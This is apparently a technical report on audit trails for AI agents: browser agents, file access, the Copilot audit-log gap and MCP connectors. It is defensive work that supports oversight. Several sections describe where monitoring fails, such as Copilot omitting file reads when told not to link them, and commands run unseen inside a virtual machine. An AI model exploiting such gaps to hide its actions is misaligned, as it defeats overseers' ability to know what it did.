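The website can then log the address as the agent's identifier and search for it as it would for a network address. A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't identify the user, so the supplier might learn which company's agent submitted the form, but not which employee set the task or which session it belonged to. An agent may sign additional headers (lines of information sent with a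 request), so an operator could include a session identifier, but the draft doesn't define one.

The signature may also cover as little of the request as the website's domain and the address of the public key. Such a signature is valid for any page and any content on that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Someone who captured a signed request could reuse its signature to send the same site a different form.

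To protect the form's contents, the agent must also add and sign a digest, which is a fingerprint of those contents. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and requiring a digest would force agents to hold uploads in memory before sending them. That is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but a signature without a digest is weak evidence of a contract renewal because it doesn't cover the terms the agent submitted.

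Signing is also voluntary, so an unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign. Operators are supposed to remove old public keys, so a supplier that wants to check a signature a year later must have saved the key and the signed parts of the request.

Evidence on the adoption of signed requests in 2026 is thin. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its browser agent Operator and that Google is experimenting with signatures. It adds that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check them. None of this shows how much agent traffic is signed. According to the same blog, the working group's standards were due for review by the end of April, but the text was still a draft in September.

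Operator also used a browser on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could sign everything the browser sent. Signing is harder when an agent runs in an employee's own Chrome, because the browser would have to sign the agent's requests but not the employee's, even when both are using the same site.

### ChatGPT Atlas and its replacements

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent mode, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, Atlas did not produce Compliance API logs or connect to SIEM or eDiscovery tools. OpenAI also warned that customers' retention and deletion rules might not cover browsing data or agent activity, and advised companies not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data. It still made Atlas available by default on its Business plan, while Enterprise administrators had to switch it on.

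OpenAI still described the logs as missing in late July 2026. A notice on its community forum, *Atlas is scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026*, then gave the shutdown date, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* later confirmed the withdrawal. By December 2026, the statement about missing logs therefore applied to a discontinued browser. There is no sign that OpenAI added the logs before it retired Atlas.

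The gap still affects investigations of earlier work. Atlas's browsing history did not transfer automatically to other browsers, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it can recover data users did not export. A company investigating a form an agent submitted through Atlas in May 2026 would have to rely on the employee's ChatGPT conversations, any browser data left on the computer and the website's own records. It should preserve that browser data before anyone deletes it.

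OpenAI has replaced its Atlas browser with several ways to browse. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a browser inside the Codex desktop app and a feature, Browser Use, that lets Codex work with websites through that browser or a Chrome extension. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* reports that OpenAI was also introducing a remote browser on its own servers, where agents can carry out tasks.

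It is unclear how well audit logs cover these replacements. OpenAI records changes to Codex policies in the workspace audit logs, so a company can see when an administrator changed a policy on browser use. But OpenAI's description of its compliance logs doesn't mention browser actions. Since vendors report that the Codex logs contain tool calls, browser commands may well be among them. A company can check by asking Codex to submit a harmless test form and then searching the logs for the page's address, the typed text and the click.

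### Claude in Chrome

According to Anthropic's documentation, the Compliance API provides transcripts of the built-in chat in the company's browser extension. These transcripts include Claude's tool calls and are labeled `claude_in_chrome`.

The `claude_in_chrome` label identifies the product a session came from, so it doesn't cover all of Claude's work in Chrome. Anthropic also lets employees start a task in the desktop app and have Claude carry it out through the extension. A session that began in Cowork would presumably keep Cowork's label, so an auditor who searched only for `claude_in_chrome` would miss it. Searching the transcripts from every product for browser tool calls is safer.

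The extension's side panel can run as a Cowork session, though on Enterprise plans an administrator must first enable Cowork in Anthropic's cloud. The documentation doesn't make clear whether Anthropic then stores side-panel sessions as remote sessions. If it does, employees could delete the transcripts, which they can't do with local sessions. An administrator should test this before changing the setting.

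Anthropic returns no transcripts of the built-in chat for organisations set up for HIPAA. In these organisations, the extension stays off until an owner enables it. If an owner does, the organisation will have no chat transcripts of the browser activity that follows.

Claude can also change browsers during a task. Employees choose either Chrome or the desktop app's built-in browser as the preferred one. According to Anthropic, if that browser isn't available and the employee hasn't asked for a particular one, Claude tells the employee and continues in the other. An investigator who checks only Chrome's history could then wrongly conclude that Claude never visited the supplier's site.

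Administrators can limit Claude to approved websites or block particular ones, and the same lists apply to both browsers. This reduces the number of sites whose records an auditor has to check. It can also help the auditor tell an employee's actions from Claude's. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads but Claude's tools don't work on it, so any form submitted from that page in that browser probably came from the employee.

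### Gemini in Chrome

Google's Gemini assistant can carry out tasks in Chrome through a feature called auto browse. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that the agent keeps a work log in the browser tab and that Chrome's history marks the background pages the agent visited as agent actions. The history therefore separates some of the agent's visits from the employee's, which a website's own log usually cannot do.

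Both records are for the employee, however. Employees can normally delete their browser history unless company policy prevents it. Berschadski, a product director for Chrome Enterprise, doesn't describe an equivalent log for administrators or explain how long the work log is kept and whether anyone can export it.

Google gives administrators more control over auto browse than information about its actions. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies that allow or block the feature on particular web addresses. Google (2025) also includes Gemini in Chrome in the usage reports for its Gemini app. Those reports can help a company see how much employees use Gemini, but not which form an agent submitted. Of the three products, only Claude in Chrome has a documented way for administrators to retrieve individual browser commands.

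Auto browse's availability also changed during the year. The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague* covered its announcement for businesses in spring 2026, but in May Google's administrator page still listed it as unavailable to managed users. By August, Berschadski was describing employees' use of it. A company that checked its logs in May may need to check them again.

### What managed browsers and proxies add

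Companies can also collect records from the browser itself. Google's *Chrome log events* describes a searchable record of events, including visits to unsafe sites, in Chrome browsers that a company manages through central policies. Berschadski adds that Google's paid data loss prevention service inspects transfers by agents as well as by employees. Because these records don't come from the agent's harness, they may include a visit or upload that is missing from the transcript.

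An event in a managed browser may still identify only the employee. A company that uses auto browse should check whether centrally logged events carry the same agent label as Chrome's history. It also has to account for browsers inside other programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists a separate guide to browser policies for the ChatGPT desktop app, so the company's Chrome settings and logs may not cover that app.

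A web proxy can cover every browser on a computer whose traffic passes through it. It also records background requests that the agent never receives. Without decryption, its records don't reliably distinguish a form submission from an ordinary page view on the same domain. Decrypting the traffic lets it save all six values from the renewal form, but it may also save passwords and personal data that the company then has to protect.

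The proxy can provide some evidence of whether Claude or an employee was acting. Claude in Chrome sends its chat traffic to Anthropic's usual addresses and also uses a connection that it shares with the desktop app. If traffic to Anthropic and requests to the supplier alternate every few seconds, Claude was probably filling in the form. However, an employee could produce the same pattern by asking Claude for advice while filling in the form by hand.

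A company's proxy is least useful when the browser, like the web fetches described earlier, runs on the provider's servers. If an agent submits the form through OpenAI's remote browser, the proxy records only the employee's connection to ChatGPT, so the company has to ask OpenAI or the supplier for a first-hand record of the submission.

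## Actions on local files and shared drives

Reading a contract, unlike submitting a form on a supplier's website, changes at most the file's last-access time. If no software logged the read when it happened, an investigator cannot reconstruct it from the file later. Which software could have logged it depends on how the agent reached the file, and most of the relevant logging settings are off by default.

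### Three routes to the same contract

In the renewal example, the contract is on a shared drive that appears as an ordinary folder on the employee's laptop. The simplest way for the agent to read it is with a file tool in the harness, which opens the contract under the employee's account and saves its path and text in the session transcript. The laptop fetches the file from the file server, which can log the account, the laptop's network address and the file's path.

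The agent could also use a shell command, a text instruction to the operating system. The transcript then contains only the command and its printed output. If the agent searches a folder of 200 contracts for the word "renewal" and gets three matching lines, the transcript contains at most three file names, although the search program opened all 200 files. If the agent runs a script that was already on the drive, the transcript may contain the script's name but not its code, and someone may have changed the code since the run.

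The third route applies if the company keeps the contract in a cloud document service such as Microsoft's SharePoint. An assistant running on the same vendor's servers can read the contract there, without involving the laptop or a company file server.

| Route | Harness | Laptop's operating system | Storage service | Account named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tool | Path and text | The harness opening the file, if the laptop has suitable monitoring | File, account, laptop's address | Employee |
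| Shell command | Command and printed output | The search program, and possibly the harness that started it | Events for each file opened | Employee |
| Cloud assistant | The vendor holds this record and decides what customers see | A connection to the vendor | An audit event from the assistant, the storage service or both | Employee, possibly with the assistant in another field |

The logs for every route show the employee's account, so an investigator needs another detail to tell the agent's reads from the employee's. On the laptop, this is the name of the program that opened the file.

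### File auditing in Windows

Windows can log each access to a file, but only after an administrator switches on the audit policy and adds an entry to the file's system access control list (SACL) specifying which accounts and types of access to log. Microsoft's *Audit File System*, written for Windows 7 to 8.1 and the server versions of that period, gives the policy's default as "Not configured". Switching on the policy alone has little effect because the default SACLs produce no events.

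With both in place, a read produces event 4663. According to Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object*, the event includes the account, the file's path, the type of access, and the name and number of the process (the running program) responsible. That process would be the harness if the agent used a file tool, or the search program if it used a shell command. In the second case, the investigator would have to trace the search program back to the harness. The process number helps with this because Windows can also log an event when each program starts.

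For a shared drive, however, Windows applies the SACL on the computer that stores the file. Event 4663 therefore appears in the file server's log, and the process that opened the file is the server's file-sharing software. The log records the employee's account but not that an agent was using it. To find out which program requested the contract, the company needs separate monitoring on the laptop, such as endpoint security software.

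Windows has two more settings for shared folders. The File Share setting logs one event for each connection to a share. Microsoft's *Audit Detailed File Share* explains that the Detailed File Share setting logs event 5145 every time someone accesses a file or folder in a share. Shares have no SACLs, so this setting covers every shared file on the server, including any an administrator might have forgotten to mark for auditing. Its events also include the client's network address, which the file-system events lack.

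Microsoft describes the volume of log events on file servers as high, and advises logging successful access only if a company really needs to track all of it. An older edition of Microsoft's *Audit Detailed File Share* gives the default setting as "Not configured", as did *Audit File Share*. A company that has never changed these settings may therefore have no record on its file server of an agent reading files.

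Failed attempts can also be missing from the logs. If an agent tries to open a salary file and the file's own permissions stop it, event 4663 won't appear, because it records only access that took place. The server won't log a 5145 failure either, because those occur only when the share itself refuses access, according to Microsoft's *5145(S, F): A network share object was checked*. Event 4656, which covers requests to open a file, can record the attempt if the administrator has enabled it. The attempt had no effect on the file, but it may be the first sign that an agent is looking for things outside its task.

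### File auditing in Linux

The Linux audit system logs events according to rules that an administrator writes in advance, as Red Hat's *Auditing the system* explains. One type of rule, called a watch, names a file or directory and the types of access to log (reading, writing, executing or changing attributes). A watch on a directory covers everything below it except mount points, according to Debian's *audit.rules.7*. Mount points are directories where Linux attaches other drives, normally including shared drives. For example, if `/home/anna/shared` is a network drive, a watch on `/home` doesn't cover the contracts stored there, and the administrator needs a separate rule for that drive.

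Linux can also leave out an agent because of how the agent started. When someone logs in, the system gives their session a login ID, which their programs keep even if they switch to another account. An agent that an employee starts from a terminal therefore has the employee's login ID. An agent that starts as a background service usually has none. The log shows this as 4294967295, which is how −1 prints, according to *audit.rules(7)*.

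Administrators often exclude processes without a login ID to keep routine system activity out of the log. Red Hat's *Defining Audit Rules*, for an older release, gives a sample rule that logs deleted and renamed files but excludes these processes. If an agent running as a service deleted contracts from the drive, this rule would not log the deletions.

As with websites, giving the agent its own account helps on both systems. It also lets a Windows administrator write SACL entries that log everything the agent's account does without logging everyone else. A separate account is practical for an agent on a server but harder for one in a desktop app, which normally runs under the account of whoever opened it.

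### Cowork's virtual machine

Endpoint security software could supply the program name that the file server lacks, but it can't observe all of an agent's work. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says these tools can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one.

In a Cowork session on a laptop, Cowork's file tools run directly on the laptop and read and write in folders the employee has connected. Shell commands and any code that Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine, which Anthropic isolates from the laptop's own system. This isolation limits the damage that faulty or malicious code can do, but it also prevents the company from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

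Two ways of reading the same contract can therefore leave different evidence. If Claude uses a file tool, endpoint software may be able to detect the desktop app opening the contract. If Claude searches the folder with a shell command, that software can't inspect the command or the search program. Depending on how the folder is shared, it might still detect the virtualisation software reading files for the virtual machine, but this wouldn't show what Claude was doing with them.

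By October 2026, Anthropic described cloud sessions as the default for Cowork, with local sessions still available for existing desktop deployments. In a cloud session, the harness and the code run on Anthropic's servers, where the customer's endpoint tools cannot monitor them. To read a file on the laptop, the session sends a request through the desktop app, which can open only files in connected folders. The laptop may have a record of that read, but everything Claude then does with the text happens on Anthropic's servers.

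Anthropic tells companies that depend on endpoint monitoring to account for this before they introduce Cowork. OpenAI, for example, reads its agent logs alongside endpoint alerts, but this would help little with commands run inside the virtual machine. The transcript and telemetry include those commands, but both come from Cowork itself. For files on a shared drive, the file server's log may be the only record outside Anthropic's software, which is a good reason to accept its volume.

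### The missing Copilot entries

A company can't install its own monitoring inside a cloud document service, so it relies on the vendor's audit log. In 2025, Microsoft's log turned out to have a serious gap for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents, email and chats.

Zack Korman discovered the gap on 4 July 2025 while working at Pistachio, a security training company, and described it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He was trying to generate audit entries to test a new Pistachio feature and noticed that they were unreliable. The log recorded Copilot's access to a file when he asked for a summary in the ordinary way. When he asked Copilot not to link to the file, it still gave him the summary, but the log had no record of the access.

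Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman calls the audit log empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event without the file's name. Most likely, the log had an entry for the conversation but listed no files in it. Such an entry would look like one for a question Copilot answered without files, so a reviewer would have no reason to look further. This was an omission, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Copilot invented or changed entries, although heise online's headline says it "falsified" logs.

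The flaw let an employee, such as one about to join a competitor, read files through Copilot without leaving a record of which ones. It didn't give access to forbidden files, because Copilot can read only what the signed-in user is allowed to read. According to Korman, it worked on any file, including files the user had never accessed through Copilot. Users could also trigger it by accident, as Korman had, so even a company with no dishonest employees could have gaps in its audit log.

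Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed his report as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August, Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. It rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security staff use to track a vulnerability.

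Microsoft first said that it assigns these numbers when customers need to act. Heise online notes that Microsoft had promised a year earlier to assign them to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. When Korman objected, Microsoft replied that this flaw was rated below critical. Korman accepts that this followed Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers either.

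The refusal to assign a number is defensible because customers had nothing to install, but the decision not to tell them is much harder to defend. The fix applied only to new entries, so customers' old logs might still have had gaps they didn't know about. Some customers may have relied on those logs to meet legal duties, such as HIPAA's rules on health records.

Microsoft also had an earlier chance to act. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, spoke about Copilot at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, reported Bargury's claim that attackers could use Copilot to search for data and extract it "without producing logs". The article doesn't explain how, but Korman later added a note to his post saying Bargury had found and disclosed the same problem a year before him. If so, the gap lasted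 at least eleven months.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to find and summarise a document about the audit problem without linking to or citing it. This time the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The test shows that the known trick had stopped working. However, it used only one prompt, and other requests could still produce incomplete entries.

The fix can't restore missing entries from before August 2025, but a company may find some of the same information elsewhere. Microsoft stores prompts and the AI's responses in the users' mailboxes, where eDiscovery tools can search them. An investigator could search there for phrases from the contract, if the company's retention rules haven't already removed the messages.

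### Should the assistant or the storage service write the record?

In the replies that Korman quotes, Microsoft doesn't explain what caused the flaw. The symptom suggests that Copilot built its list of accessed files from the links in its answer, so an answer without links produced an empty list. If so, the contents of the audit log depended on how the model worded its reply, which any user could influence. It would be safer for the software that fetches a file to log the read before passing the text to the model, because no later instruction about the answer could then remove the entry.

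Designers must also choose which service should log an action. When a person opens a document in SharePoint, the audit log normally has a `FileAccessed` event, but when Copilot reads the document, the log has a `CopilotInteraction` event instead. Korman considers this correct, because a `FileAccessed` event would wrongly suggest that the employee had opened the document directly. The assistant also has information that the storage service may lack, such as which prompt led to the read and which agent carried it out.

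If the assistant writes the only record, the audit relies on the program being audited to report its own reads. A harness's transcript has the same weakness. A storage service would log each read regardless of what the assistant later told the user. But its log might identify only the employee, as a Windows file server's does, and a broad search could fill it with entries for hundreds of documents unrelated to the answer.

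Keeping both the storage service's record and the assistant's record is better than keeping only one. The storage service could log each read under an event type reserved for assistants, with an identifier that also appears in the assistant's record. Reviewers could then find answers that list no files even though the storage service logged a read for them.

A fuller record does carry legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros discusses a concern from the law firm Redgrave about how much Copilot information is now available for eDiscovery. If the log shows that Copilot accessed a file for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand the file, even if Copilot only looked at it briefly during a search. A company's lawyers might prefer a list of only the files Copilot used in its answer. Security staff need the longer list, because a file can contain an attacker's hidden instructions, or reach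 someone who shouldn't see it, without Copilot citing it.

### What Copilot's audit records contain

In its documentation as of early 2026, Microsoft says that it logs Copilot interactions automatically for any organisation that has auditing enabled. These are the fields that matter most for tracing a file:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `UserId` | The account of the person using Copilot |
| `AgentId` and `AgentName` | The agent involved, such as one the company built |
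| `AccessedResources` | Files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, with each one's name, location and sensitivity label, the action taken and whether it succeeded |
| `Contexts` | The document, meeting or chat where the person was using Copilot |
| `Messages` | Identifiers for the prompt and responses, without their text |
| `AISystemPlugin` | Plug-ins, with a value that shows whether Copilot searched the web |

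This is more informative than a file server's log because the event type shows that Copilot was involved, but the named user is still the employee. In a question session that Sarah_Gilbert (2024) posted on Microsoft's community site, a Microsoft employee confirmed that Copilot's file access is attributed to the user because Copilot acts on their behalf.

An investigator looking for a particular document in Copilot audit logs should search `Contexts` as well as `AccessedResources`. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record from December 2023 in which someone uses Copilot in Word with a document called `AboutElephants.docx`. The list of accessed resources is empty, and the document appears only under `Contexts`. Newer records may differ, but searching only `AccessedResources` in older ones could miss every document that an employee had open at the time.

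The `AccessedResources` field was also empty for some products in their early months. In February 2024, Microsoft told customers in *MC720180* (2024) that the field would start to include a link to the recording when someone used Copilot in a meeting, and labelled the change a new feature. In May, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024) reported that the field had previously been empty. Anyone using records from that period needs to know when Microsoft began to fill the field for each product, because an empty list may not mean that Copilot read nothing.

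According to an undated Microsoft guide, Copilot's audit records also don't identify the device, and they don't cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are turned off. The 2026 documentation contradicts the guide's claim that the logs omit changes to Copilot's settings, so Microsoft may have removed these other limits since the guide was written.

Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether file references are complete. The documentation defines `AccessedResources` as all the resources that Copilot accessed for a request. But the compliance pages for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Cowork (Microsoft's agent for longer tasks, separate from Anthropic's Cowork) say only that events "can include" references to files. The Copilot Cowork page lists typical events such as uploading a file, starting a browser task and creating a file in the user's cloud storage, but it doesn't list reading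 an existing file. Reads may appear inside the event for the conversation. A company can check by giving the agent a harmless file to read and then searching the audit log for the file's name.

Microsoft can log employees' interactions with other companies' AI applications only after the customer enables pay-as-you-go billing, and it keeps those records for 180 days. A company that has logged Copilot for years may therefore have no record in the same system of an employee using another vendor's assistant to read a contract.

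### Reading the contract without opening the file

An agent can also get the contract's text from somewhere other than the original file. Even a file server that logs every access has no entry for this, because the agent did not open the file on the server.

An agent can get text from a search index without opening the original file. An indexing program reads documents in advance and stores their words, so an agent that searches for a renewal price may get the relevant passage straight from the index. The file's access log then shows the indexing program's read, perhaps from months earlier, but no read at the time of the search. A record of the agent's access would have to come from the search service.

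A harness may also cache fetched text to avoid fetching it again, and some agents save notes between sessions. An agent that read the contract on Monday could use its notes to answer a question about it on Thursday, and the server would have an entry only for Monday.

Synchronisation programs, which copy shared files to a laptop for offline work, create a further gap. The storage service can log the download, but if the agent reads the copy weeks later, the read takes place entirely on the laptop. Windows could log that read, but the copy doesn't normally inherit the original's SACL, so an administrator would have to set up auditing for the local folder as well. The download can also mislead an investigator, because synchronisation programs usually run under the employee's account and a bulk download may look as if the employee or the agent had opened hundreds of files.

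A log can record reads under different event names, so a search for one name can miss some of them. According to Microsoft's list of audited activities, when an administrator views a document through content explorer, a tool for browsing classified files, the event is called `LabelContentExplorerAccessedItem`. A search for `FileAccessed` alone would miss that event and all of Copilot's events. Searching for the contract's name across every type of event is safer.

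These other sources matter most when a company withdraws an agent's access. Suppose it removes the agent's access to the shared drive on 1 June and finds no reads of the contract after that date. The agent could still have used the contract's terms in July, from an index, its saved notes or a copy on a laptop. To rule this out, the company must check which of those existed on 1 June and whether the agent could still reach them.

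## Actions through plug-ins and connectors

In the renewal example, the agent posts its summary to the team channel through a connector, a separate program between the harness and the chat service. The harness can record its request to the connector and the connector's response. It has no direct record of the post itself, because that step happens between the connector and the chat service.

### From tool call to chat post

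Under MCP, the harness includes a component called the client. The standard calls the connector a server, even if it runs on the employee's laptop. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes the messages they exchange. A chat post takes five steps:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the connector returns the name, description and expected inputs of each tool. The harness passes these to the model.
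2. The model outputs a tool call, for example to `post_message`, with a channel and a text.
3. The client sends the connector a `tools/call` request with the same name and arguments and a request number.
4. The connector contacts the chat service and presents a credential, usually a token (a secret string that works like a password).
5. The connector returns a result to the client, and the harness gives it to the model.

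MCP does not cover step 4. The session transcript normally contains the request and the result, and the connector's developer decides what the result contains. If a connector returned "Message posted" before the chat service accepted the message, and the service then rejected it, the transcript would still show the message as posted.

One post can also take several calls. A connector that needs more information, such as confirmation of the channel, can return a result marked `input_required`. The client then repeats the call with the answer and a new request number, so an auditor who counted each `tools/call` as a post would count two. A crash can also lead to a duplicate post. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), which covers connectors on the user's own machine, the client should restart a connector that stops unexpectedly and can resend any unfinished request. If the connector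 crashed after posting but before replying, the resent request would post the summary again, but the harness would receive only one successful result.

Some connectors split an action across several calls. The specification gives the example of a shopping cart, where one call creates a basket and returns an identifier, and later calls use that identifier to add items. A chat connector could handle drafts in the same way. The call that publishes the message would then contain the draft's identifier but not the channel or the text, so a reviewer would also need the earlier call.

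### What the specification requires about logging

The 28 July 2026 version of the MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that clients log tool usage for audit purposes. It requires connectors to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs, but not to keep logs. A connector that keeps no record of its actions can therefore comply fully with MCP.

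MCP also has a Logging feature, but it is for diagnostic messages such as "connection failed". According to the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a connector must not send these messages unless the client asks for them in its request, and even then it may send none. The client may keep or discard them. They must not contain personal identifying information, so naming the employee behind a post would break the rules.

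Some software also removes details that an auditor would want. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* page for its official PHP toolkit, the toolkit drops messages less serious than a warning unless the client changes the level, so it would normally drop a routine report of a successful post. The toolkit also forwards only the message's text, so if a developer attached the channel name as a separate detail, it would not reach the client.

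The July version deprecated the feature, and the PHP page gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for its removal. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's (MCP) Python toolkit, nothing within the protocol replaces it, and developers should instead write to the connector's error stream or use OpenTelemetry. Auditors lose little, because the feature was never a reliable record of actions. But a company that wants connector logs has to arrange them separately with each developer or host. That could take a lot of work, since a study cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

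The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also made it harder to group a connector's log entries by conversation, because it removed the session identifier that remote connectors could use for this. Clients should now give their name and version with each request, which identifies the product but not the employee or the task.

The same version describes optional fields for a correlation identifier, a value passed along with an action so that its separate log records can be matched. An investigator could use it to match the records of the harness, the connector and the chat service only if the harness sent it, the connector logged it and passed it on, and the chat service logged it too.

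### Local and remote connectors

The harness starts a local connector as a program on the employee's computer and exchanges text with it through the program's input and output streams. A remote connector runs on a server elsewhere, and the client sends it each message as a web request. The client may run on the employee's computer or in the AI provider's cloud, which affects what the company can monitor.

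| Record | Local connector | Remote connector, called from the laptop | Remote connector, called from the provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Tool name, arguments and reply | The same | The same |
| Laptop's operating system | The connector starting and its network connections | The harness's connection to the connector | A connection to the AI provider, at most |
| Company's network gateway | A connection to the chat service | A connection to the connector's host | Nothing about the connector |
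| Connector's own log | On the laptop, if anyone keeps it | With the connector's host | With the connector's host |
| Network address in the chat service's log | The company's | The connector host's | The connector host's |

A local connector may write a log to its error stream, but the specification allows the client to capture, forward or ignore it. So a connector could log every post correctly and the client could still discard the log. A company that installs its own local connectors can avoid this by having them write to a file or send events to a central collector.

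For a remote connector, the host holds the log and decides what customers receive from it. If an agent uses the connector to post to a chat service, the company's network gateway doesn't record the connection to that service, because it starts at the host. An investigator who searched the gateway's log for the chat service's domain would therefore find none of the agent's posts.

A product's settings may not show whether its remote calls start on the laptop or in the provider's cloud. A company can test this by temporarily blocking the connector's domain on its own network and asking the agent to use the connector. If the call still works, it probably comes from that cloud.

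### Effects that the call does not reveal

A connector can take actions that its tool call doesn't name. To carry out `post_message`, for example, it might create the channel, invite a guest, save a copy of the message in its own database and send the text to a translation company. The harness would still log only one request and one reply.

The risk is greater on a laptop because a local connector may also be able to read the employee's files. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* warns that users may be unable to see which commands a poorly restricted local connector runs, and recommends limiting the connector's access to files and the network. If such a connector opened a salary file while posting the summary, the session transcript would have no tool call for the read. File auditing on the laptop could record the read, but only if an administrator had set it up beforehand.

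Connectors can describe their tools' effects through labels called annotations. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that a developer can use these to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to reach outside its local environment. But the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An auditor therefore shouldn't leave a tool out of an investigation merely because its developer labelled it read-only.

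The tool's name can also fail to show what a call did, because a connector's tools may change over time. For example, `post_message` might send only to staff in March and also copy an outside partner in June. Anthropic's transcripts omit the tool definitions. A company's own dated copy of them would show a new description but not a change in the connector's code.

Two connectors can also have tools with the same name, such as `search`. MCP recommends unique tool names only within a single connector, and warns that connector names may not be unique either. A log should therefore include the address of a remote connector, or the program path and version of a local one.

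### Whose credential the connector uses

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that one action may involve four parties: the agent that chose it, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. The receiving service normally identifies the account attached to the credential. The table shows how this applies to the chat post.

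| Credential that the connector presents | Account the chat service can log | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| One service account for all users | The shared account | Which employee or agent was responsible |
| A separate token for each employee | The employee, and possibly the connector | Which agent made the call |
| The employee's token for another application, passed on unchanged | The employee, possibly with the wrong application | That a connector forwarded the request |
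| A separate account for the agent | The agent | Which employee set the task |

If a connector uses a shared account, fifty employees' agents could post to a chat service under one name. The service's log would record each post but not whose agent made it. The connector might be able to identify which client sent each request, but the company could trace a post to an employee only if the connector had logged that client.

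Giving each employee a separate token solves much of this problem but creates another. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, notes that the audit trail is then correct but the connector holds a store of powerful credentials, often without suitable expiry dates. Although the trail identifies the right employee, it may still not distinguish between that employee's agents, because a connector that serves many clients can send the chat service the same application identifier for all of them.

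MCP forbids connectors from accepting a token issued for another service and passing it on, partly because the receiving service's log may then attribute the request to the wrong source. In early 2026, Apollo's *Limitations* nevertheless described this behaviour in Apollo MCP Server, a connector for company data. Apollo explained that the receiving services often need the user's identity to decide which data that user may access. The connector can meet this need by obtaining its own token for each user, which would also let the receiving service identify the connector.

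The employee's name can also be missing from the AI provider's session list. In Anthropic's Compliance API, either a user or an agent owns each remote session. For example, an agent owns each run of a scheduled Cowork task in the cloud and can own Claude Tag sessions, which someone starts by mentioning Claude in Slack. Filtering remote sessions by an employee's identifier leaves out every session owned by an agent, including those the employee started. It is safer to retrieve all sessions for the period and check the separate field that records who started each one, although that field can be blank for Claude Tag sessions.

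### What the receiving service's log adds

The chat service can record messages as they were stored, including those that never passed through the connector. After the crash described earlier, its record would show the duplicate summary as two messages with different identifiers. It would also help establish whether a message was posted when the call timed out and the harness has no result.

Some services can also distinguish agents' actions from people's. In the announcement of the July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, said that agents make nearly 20% of the service's monthly interactive queries. To calculate that share, Honeycomb must be able to separate agents' queries from people's in its records, at least roughly. Parker doesn't explain how it does this, but it can probably identify agents' queries because they arrive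 through its own MCP connector.

A service that runs its own connector can keep a useful log because it both receives the tool call and carries out the action. It could store the client's name, the tool and the resulting query in one entry. If another company runs the connector, the service receives an ordinary request, and the credential may be the only sign that an agent was involved. This gives buyers a reason to prefer the service's own connector, provided that customers can get the log.

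### Connector calls inside code

In Cowork and Claude Code, connector tools are named `mcp__<connector>__<tool>`. If a connector called `chat` has a tool called `post_message`, a reviewer can find chat posts by searching the transcripts for `mcp__chat__post_message`. That search finds nothing in transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Science desktop app, because the app calls connectors from code. The model writes a program, a tool called `repl` runs it, and the transcript contains one `repl` call with the program as its input.

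Here is an invented program that posts a summary to several channels. The form of the arguments is also invented:

```
for channel in open("channels.txt").read().splitlines():
    host.mcp("chat", "post_message", channel, summary)
print("done")
```

Suppose an agent runs a program that posts a message to each channel listed in `channels.txt`. If the file lists 40 channels, the program posts 40 messages, but the transcript has only one tool call, with the result "done". A reviewer can see that the program was meant to post messages, but not how many it posted or where. To find out, the reviewer would need the file as it was when the program ran, and it may have changed since.

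Connector output appears in the transcript only if the program prints it. In this example, the chat service might return an identifier for each of the 40 messages, but the program discards them. A program that ignored errors could also print "done" after some of the posts had failed. A program might also contain a connector call that never ran because a condition was false, so finding `host.mcp` in the code doesn't prove that the agent used the connector.

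Anthropic advises companies to set the size limit on tool inputs to its maximum and search the code itself. A text search finds `host.mcp` when the call is written out, but it could miss a program that loads the call from a saved file. Claude Science also creates separate sessions for some of its background work, including delegated tasks in newer versions, and the search should cover those sessions too.

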